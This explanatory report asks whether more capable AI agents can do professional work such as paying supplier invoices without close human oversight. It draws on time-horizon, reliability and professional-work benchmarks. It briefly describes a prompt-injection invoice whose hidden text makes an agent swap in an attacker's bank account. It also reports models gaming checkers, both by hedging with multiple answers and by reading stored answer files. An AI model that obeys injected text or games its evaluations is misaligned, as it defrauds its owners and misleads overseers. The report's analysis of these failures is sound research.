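# Will more capable AI systems become trustworthy enough for professional work without close human oversight?

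## What would it take to trust an AI system with professional work?

Companies now give AI systems work that used to go to bookkeepers, programmers, analysts and paralegals. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, code and commands. They do much of the work well, but that doesn't mean a business can use the results without a person checking each one. Researchers disagree about whether better models will make that possible.

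Paying suppliers is a good test case because it is common, routine work that involves money. Invoices arrive by email, and somebody opens each one, works out who sent it, compares it with what the company ordered, enters it in the accounts and later releases the payment. Software companies already sell AI systems for most of this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says the company's product monitors a mailbox for invoices, analyses them and shows drafts to a human supervisor. It stops when it cannot identify the vendor, and Microsoft states that it does not post any documents. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, reported in August 2026 that its agent had prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* explains that a human or a separate system must still approve the release of the money.

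A company could have three different reasons for withholding that last step. The agent may be unable to do the task, for example because it misreads a scanned invoice or cannot match a part delivery to the order. It may be able to do the task but not every time, booking an invoice correctly on Monday but putting the same one in the wrong account on Tuesday. Or an outsider may be able to make the agent act against its owner. Anyone can email a company an invoice, and *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes one with hidden text that makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads to make it serve the attacker.

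Doing well on one of these is only weak evidence that a system will do well on the others. An agent might process ten thousand legitimate invoices without an error and still pay the first fraudulent one that comes with a cleverly worded email.

### Capability and the time horizon

Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The invoice agent's tools are a mailbox, the accounting system and perhaps the bank's payment interface. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop. Researchers rarely test a model without a scaffold, and the same model can do better or worse in a different one, so a claim about what "the model" can do is usually a claim about the model and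 scaffold together.

The time horizon is a widely used measure of capability: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It runs the agent on each task several times. Then it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With time on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

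p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours is predicted to fail half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. If we assume for simplicity that β is 1, the same agent has a two-hour horizon at 80% success and a horizon of roughly ten minutes at 98%. In a note by one of the study's main authors, METR (2026) warned that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify are worth automating only at 98% success or more.

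The ten-minute figure is only a rough estimate, because the formula has just two adjustable parameters and cannot fit the top of the curve separately from the rest. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Its own suite is much smaller. METR expects, but has not measured, a similar trend for horizons at high success rates as for the 50% horizon. If that is right, the strict horizon is short today but would grow about as fast, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop checking an AI system's work.

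METR finds that an agent always succeeds on some tasks near its horizon, always fails on others, and gets different results from run to run on the rest. Succeeding "half the time" therefore doesn't mean having an even chance on every task. A manager who knew which tasks were which could delegate a good deal, but the horizon doesn't show this.

METR's tasks are self-contained, have success criteria that a program can check, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the company could do in two hours. Such tests leave out knowledge gained on the job, such as an accounts clerk's memory that one supplier double-bills every December. Doubling an agent's time horizon also need not halve the supervision it requires, because an agent that needs half as many interventions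 will probably, in METR's view, fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws these components from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where an average success rate has never been enough to certify a machine. In its examples, an inconsistent airline agent approves only three of five identical refund requests. An agent that lacks robustness books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". An unpredictable agent reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, so its user cannot tell which answers to check. Two file-management agents with equal success rates can differ in the harm they do, if one occasionally misnames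 a folder and the other occasionally deletes documents permanently.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two invoice agents might each get 90 invoices in 100 right. If one fails only on handwritten credit notes, the company can send those to a clerk and let the rest through, but if the other fails on a different ten every week, somebody has to check all 100. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent with a fixed, identifiable set of tasks it fails on permits guardrails that an erratic one does not.

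Rabanser and colleagues grant that perfect accuracy would make the distinction between capability and reliability redundant, since an agent that never fails is reliable by definition. They think current agents are nowhere near that point. In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the bar for autonomous high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. For a company with 10,000 invoices a year, that range runs from ten wrong payments a year to one in a decade, while 99% would mean a hundred a year. The three researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this bar, but admit that they may be wrong.

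Their tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attack, so even an excellent score would leave the question about the crook open.

### Augmentation, automation and the forms of oversight

How reliable a business needs an AI system to be depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as in augmentation, or not, as in automation. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this review, since a programmer who rejects a bad suggestion is merely annoyed. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

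Air Canada's website chatbot answered customers without an employee checking its replies. It told one customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket on that advice, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages.

Whether AI augments or automates work depends on the workflow, not the model. Microsoft's invoice drafts are augmentation. Coupa's payment batches are augmentation where a person approves the release and automation where a separate system does. Tipalti, another vendor, advertises an agent that lets the finance team choose which steps need approval and require fewer as the team's confidence grows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can build a very capable agent that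 asks before every action, or let a modest one run alone on a narrow job. Customers also seem to distinguish between augmentation and automation. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* reports a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, in which 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills and 21% wanted it to pay them.

Human oversight is wider than review before the fact. It covers any arrangement in which a person approves, monitors or audits what an AI system does, and it takes three main forms:

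- Approval of each action: nothing binding happens until a person signs off. The clerk clicks "release" on every payment.
- Supervision with power to intervene: the agent proceeds on its own while a person watches and can stop it, for instance during a two-hour hold before payments leave the bank.
- Audit afterwards: a person examines the record once the work is done, perhaps a random forty payments a month, and corrects what went wrong.

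The usual terms for these are used inconsistently. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used all three on a London panel in September 2026, according to Mondaq. He used "in command" to mean sign-off on every binding action, "in the loop" to mean a person who can redirect the agent while it works, and "on the loop" to mean supervision. Tipalti, however, uses "human-in-the-loop" for its approval settings. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to AI in military settings, adds "after-the-loop" for later review, and warns that many people who use these terms never define which loop they mean.

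A company can drop approval without dropping supervision or audit. It could let the agent pay known suppliers up to €500 without a signature, keep the two-hour hold and the monthly sample, and still require a signature whenever a supplier's bank details change. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*, Emily Nash-Walker of the invoice-software company Tungsten Automation describes a similar division, in which routine payments go through automatically while large amounts and unusual geographies can still go to a person. Even at the top of the five-level scale that Feng and colleagues propose, where the agent makes every decision itself, the user still has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

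Approval, supervision and audit differ in how much harm a person can still prevent. Approval can prevent a wrong payment, while supervision prevents it only if somebody notices in time. An audit comes too late for that payment, though it may reveal that the agent has overpaid one supplier since March. The case for giving up approval is therefore strongest where mistakes are small and reversible and the records are good. Approval also protects less than it seems to if the approver approves without checking, which Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping" and list among the unsolved problems of agent design.

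### Three disputed forecasts

The first forecast is that useful but unreliable systems will keep needing human oversight. The sharpest disagreement is over whether people will still have to approve the systems' work. If the forecast is right, people will keep signing off payments, contracts and code, and the time they spend on review will limit how much time the agents save. If it is wrong, sign-off will disappear from routine work and then from more important work, and staff will handle exceptions and audit samples. Shah expects a partial shift away from sign-off. He expects a person to sign off or share in the decision in most live use for the next six to twelve months, and thinks more repeatable work can move to supervision within 24 to 36 months.

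A separate forecast is that prompt injection and other security weaknesses will limit adoption. If so, companies would keep any agent that reads outside email away from their bank accounts, and would give up the most valuable uses as a result. The forecast could prove wrong because someone finds a technical fix, or because companies treat hijacking as they treat card fraud, capping the losses and continuing to use the agents. The title of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests there may never be a fix, but companies could still adopt agents widely even if the attacks always remain possible.

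The remaining dispute is about domain transfer, which means applying competence from one field of work to another in which the system had less training or none. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. The forecast is that competence will transfer better between professions with each model generation. If so, a model trained mainly on code would also get better at supply contracts and tax rules, and the gap between its strongest and weakest professions would narrow. Otherwise, each profession would need its own training examples, expert graders and software scaffold, and a field such as bookkeeping would have to wait until somebody paid for them. Improvement in every profession at once would not settle the dispute, because the developers might have trained the model on each of them.

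## How much professional work can AI systems complete to an acceptable standard?

The answer depends a great deal on the kind of work and on who judges it. The benchmark scores below measure capability, not reliability. By February 2026, specialists rated the best AI system's output at least as good as a professional's on about three-quarters of the office tasks in GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. The best system completed 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably in February, and about 16% by July. The top score on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, rose from 24% in January 2026 to 84% in November, partly because the benchmark's maker revised the test.

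### Comparing the work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These are the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages and that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced in response. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment that meets World Health Organization standards, and another is to draw a diagram of where a touring band's microphones and speakers go on stage.

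To grade a task, people from the same occupation compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. They aren't told which is which, though some may have guessed, because Grok's deliverables occasionally mentioned Grok by name. A comparison takes over an hour, and two human graders agree only 71% of the time. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original results, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of all three benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. The model won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, so graders preferred its version more than twice as often as the human's.

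Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called the work "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23% they preferred the AI's version, and in most of the rest they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so fewer than one in five of its deliverables were unfit for use. Catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, made up about 3% of the losing deliverables. That is nearly 2% of all GPT-5's deliverables, which is a high rate for work that nobody checks.

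Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by letting the model try, reviewing the result and redoing whatever wasn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert needs alone and w the model's win rate. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but with w at 39% the whole arrangement was only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. If w rose to 60% and reviews took just as long, the same formula would give about 1.5.

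Newer GDPval figures are hard to compare with these. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page from the company behind APEX-Agents, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 86.7% on the published tasks, with no explanation of who or what graded them. On an extended version with 132 new tasks, Opus 5.5 drops to 75.8%. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have been trained on the published ones. Opus 5.5 also leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, but its chess-style ratings are based on comparing AI systems with each other, so a system could rank first and still do worse than a human professional on most tasks.

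The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers on Upwork to complete. The projects span 23 fields and, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge, as a reasonable client would, whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

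The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and on 4.17% early in 2026. The latest figures, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* initially gave 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The corrected figure of 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 were released after these tests, so the best current system may well do better.

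Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and a computer with little of the relevant software. The 2026 runs allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Better conditions can't explain all of the rise, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of these improvements, and the three newest models' scores differ widely under similar conditions. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the others had $50, which the Center for AI Safety justifies by the model's higher price per token.

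### Checking the work against a list

Mercor, which sells expert-written training data to AI developers, built the APEX-Agents benchmark with the same kind of experts. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a client project. One person played the partner and others played the analysts or the client. They emailed each other and produced real spreadsheets and reports. This produced 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by searching those files. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts.

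For each task, an expert listed about four statements that must be true of a correct answer. An AI model checks each statement, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 test judgements. An agent solves the task only if every statement is true of its answer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in January 2026, solving 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt.

The same model met an average of 39.5% of the criteria, a much higher figure. The gap is even wider in Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*, where Grok 4.5 meets 52.2% of the criteria in corporate law but fully solves only 25.4% of the tasks. Partial credit helps developers track progress, but it is a poor guide to whether a person can stop checking the work. An agent that enters the right supplier, date and amount for an invoice but books it to the wrong account has met three out of four criteria, and somebody still has to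 find and correct the entry.

Mercor has used both measures for its public rankings, so the scores are easy to misread. The leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranked models by the average share of criteria they met. GPT-6 Astra led corporate law, meeting an average of 67.9% of the criteria. Days later Mercor released version 1.1, which ranks models by the share of tasks they fully solve. Claude Fable 5.1 led that ranking, fully solving 68.6% of the tasks.

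The 68.6% also cannot be compared with the original 24.0%, even though both count full solutions. In July, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). The checker looked for the correct answer and ignored any wrong ones beside it. Version 1.1 has 80 revised tasks for each of the three fields, clearer information in the project files and a new checker that gives such hedged answers zero. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

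Models also made real progress on the old version. Mercor reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 49.6% of its tasks, twice the January record, and Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* independently measured 47.1% for the same model. Hedging may have helped some models in that period, but the two results are close enough that Mercor's own setup is unlikely to have produced the gain. Scores on version 1.1 have kept rising. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, and by November another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, had reached 84.2%. GPT-6 Astra stood out more for its consistency than for its average score, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Mercor ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, at 71.5%, on a separate set of 100 accounting tasks, which is closer to the invoice clerk's job.

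Mercor's business is a reason for some caution about its scores. The company advertises more than 50,000 training tasks on the same page as its leaderboards, and it gains when AI developers care about their rank. A developer could buy tasks that closely resemble the test, which would raise its model's score more than the model's general ability. Other developers could have trained on the original tasks without paying, because Mercor published them with their checklists and model answers. The scores could still be right, but they are weaker evidence than the same scores from a tester with nothing to sell.

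### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham's review makes it possible to compare the three benchmarks at a single date, before Mercor changed its test.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work | Past commissions on Upwork | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | About 2 hours |
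| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | A short written answer |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many files, most of them irrelevant |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Evaluators in the role of the client | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both have people judge the AI's work, and under nearly the same rule, it passes if it is at least as good as a professional's. Partial credit therefore can't explain the gap between 74% and 4%, but a difference in how strict the judges are might. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI gets its GDPval graders to think like a paying customer and look past the surface of a document, while the Remote Labor Index instructs its evaluators to do so.

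Task length seems to matter within some kinds of work, but it doesn't account for much of the gap between the benchmarks. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. On GDPval, the models do best on tasks of under two hours and get steadily worse as tasks lengthen, much as METR's time horizon would predict. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, where longer jobs were if anything slightly more likely to succeed. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three, and in February the best model still failed 70% of them.

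File types probably explain more. The index includes Upwork projects only if evaluators could judge the result by looking or listening, so most are multimedia work, which agents do with graphical software that they operate badly. Even ordinary office formats gave GPT-5 trouble in 2025. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then added instructions to convert each page to an image and inspect it. The black squares disappeared, the PowerPoint figure fell to 64% and the win rate rose by five percentage points. This simple fix suggests that agents do poorly partly because they don't look at what they have made, although a 3D model is much harder to inspect than a slide.

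Missing context can't explain the gap either, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both include everything the agent needs. But missing context is a reason to expect lower success in an ordinary office than on either benchmark. When OpenAI cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5's results got worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents places some requirements in old emails and documents, and the system prompt tells agents that useful information may be there. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 still searched the messages in only about 15% of their runs, though both did considerably better when they searched. The invoice agent would also have to search old messages to find last year's email about a supplier who bills twice.

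Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think even a perfect score would mean AI had automated a profession. In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work, with no client to question and no company policy to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming, where people spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking.

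### When an expert examines the result

Automatic checks are much cheaper than experts, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opens the files and compares the two deliverables. The judge was tuned until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at the geometry, which is what current agents are worst at.

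Programming has a similar contrast. Mercor lists Opus 5.5 at 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a fix to a program counts if it passes automated tests. FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks devised by maintainers of open-source projects, tests whether a project would accept the change into its code, including whether it stays within scope and follows the project's conventions. Opus 5.5 leads there too, with 54.6%. The tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of stricter judging alone, but a manager who relied on the SWE-bench score would expect far fewer rejected changes than the FrontierCode score implies.

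In law, too, producing a finished document is harder for AI systems than getting the answer right. Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents but 27.4% on a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, which requires complete memos and marked-up contracts. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's test that gives no credit to a document containing a material invented fact, even if it meets every other requirement.

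*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied most heavily on expert judgment. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

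The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. A person stepped in only for problems such as a software bug in the scaffold. This surprised the project's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents started from sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have got them rejected.

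The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have come out since. The work was also about as open-ended as professional work gets, and an agent that can't do original research might still reconcile accounts well.

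The agents could send drafts of their papers to an AI reviewer, which saw nothing else and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched those the human experts later raised, but it mixed the serious ones with a lot of minor points. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. A reviewer that can recognise bad work would be valuable to anyone who wants fewer human checks. But both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer had recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

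## Does reliability improve as fast as capability?

Two AI agents that process invoices can have the same 90% success rate but fail in different ways. One always gets the same 10% of invoices wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of getting each invoice wrong. A benchmark that runs each task once would score both at about 90%.

Running each task repeatedly distinguishes the two agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Over eight attempts, the first agent scores 90% on both, because trying again never changes its result. The second agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, so its pass@8 is almost 100%, but its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Pass@k is the right measure if somebody can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. Pass^k matters more if every attempt takes effect, as when eight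 customers ask a chatbot the same question.

Outcome consistency puts the same difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task would score 0. But an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

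### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on twelve metrics, including outcome consistency. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the team ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and simulated customers ask for refunds, changes and cancellations. The team kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

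Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing data formats, for instance turning a departure time of "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked records of the agents' actions for rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

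The metrics fall under four dimensions:

- Consistency averages outcome consistency with two other measures, of how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how steady its costs are.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, up to a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
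- Safety is 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, while the open web used in GAIA offers more ways to fail.

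### What improved and what didn't

Calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Early models were often overconfident, but recent ones are much less so, especially Anthropic's.

Discrimination is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. An invoice agent that gets 80% of invoices right and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which ones to check. If it reported 60% on every correct invoice and 50% on every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but the clerk could catch every error by checking the invoices below 55%. Discrimination has improved somewhat in newer models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models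 are worse than their predecessors.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a discrimination score of 0.72. If we pick one success and one failure at random, there is a 72% chance that GPT-5.5 was more confident about the success, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictability score is 0.844. GPT-5.5 was right on 79.5% of the tasks, and it would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence every time. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from matching its average success rate, and very little from being less confident on the tasks it got wrong. A company that wants the agent to handle the cases it is sure of and pass the rest to a person needs the agent to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

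Rabanser and colleagues find that consistency has improved little. Agents take similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their use of computing time and tokens also varies a lot, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, probably because they can solve a problem in more ways and don't use the same one each time. This variation is harmless in brainstorming, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

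Most models handle failed tools and changed data formats well, with scores close to the maximum on both. Paraphrases cause more trouble, which is odd because a crashed tool seems more disruptive than a reworded sentence. The effect is strongest on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. On τ-bench, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy.

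The newest models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Average scores still look better than the underlying behaviour. GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, but that corresponds to violations in about 6% of tasks, more than most accounts departments would accept from an unsupervised clerk. The average severity of these violations is 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1.

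### How far the conclusion holds

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics involves some judgment, although they fixed the list before running the experiments so that their expectations couldn't influence it. Agents might also become so accurate, at 99.9% or more, that unpredictable failures stop mattering. Finally, reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't think it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

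The scale of the index is part of why progress looks slow. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's scores, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. In raw scores, the two differ far more in accuracy than in reliability. But the least reliable agent is 3.3 times as far from a perfect score as the most reliable one in accuracy and 2.4 times as far in reliability, so by this measure reliability still lags, but by much less. Robustness, which makes up a third of the index, was also already near its ceiling for weak models. One agent with 27.9% accuracy scores 0.95 on it, slightly above the most reliable agent's 0.94.

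The first published results also understated consistency, because a statistical error counted any task on which the five runs disagreed as completely inconsistent. After readers pointed this out, the team adopted the formula given above. With the correction, the tracker's four most accurate agents also have its four highest outcome consistency scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. But Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* shows that on GAIA alone, the three most consistent agents have accuracies between 20% and 35%. They are probably consistent partly because they fail the same questions every time.

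A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. The formula for outcome consistency partly supports this. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. Two agents can therefore differ greatly in consistency at 80% accuracy but not at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That argument is weak for many businesses, because a company's invoices don't get harder every year. An agent could approach perfect accuracy on them while its scores on new benchmarks stay low.

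The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Rabanser and colleagues say that other scaffolds could give quite different results. The τ-bench figures rest on only 26 tasks. With just five runs per task, the second invoice agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because five runs often happen to agree. Where possible, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. An audit of the GAIA scaffold later found that agents could read the answers in a stored file or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team has closed these loopholes.

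The tracker doesn't cover the strongest current models. In late November 2026, its newest entries were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. GPT-6 Astra's strong results over four attempts on APEX-Agents may mean that consistency has since improved, but they don't measure discrimination or robustness.

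### Longer tasks and stricter success rates

METR's time horizons point to a more favourable answer, at least at 80% reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with 207. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% or more with confidence, so any figure for them depends on an assumption about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

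Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

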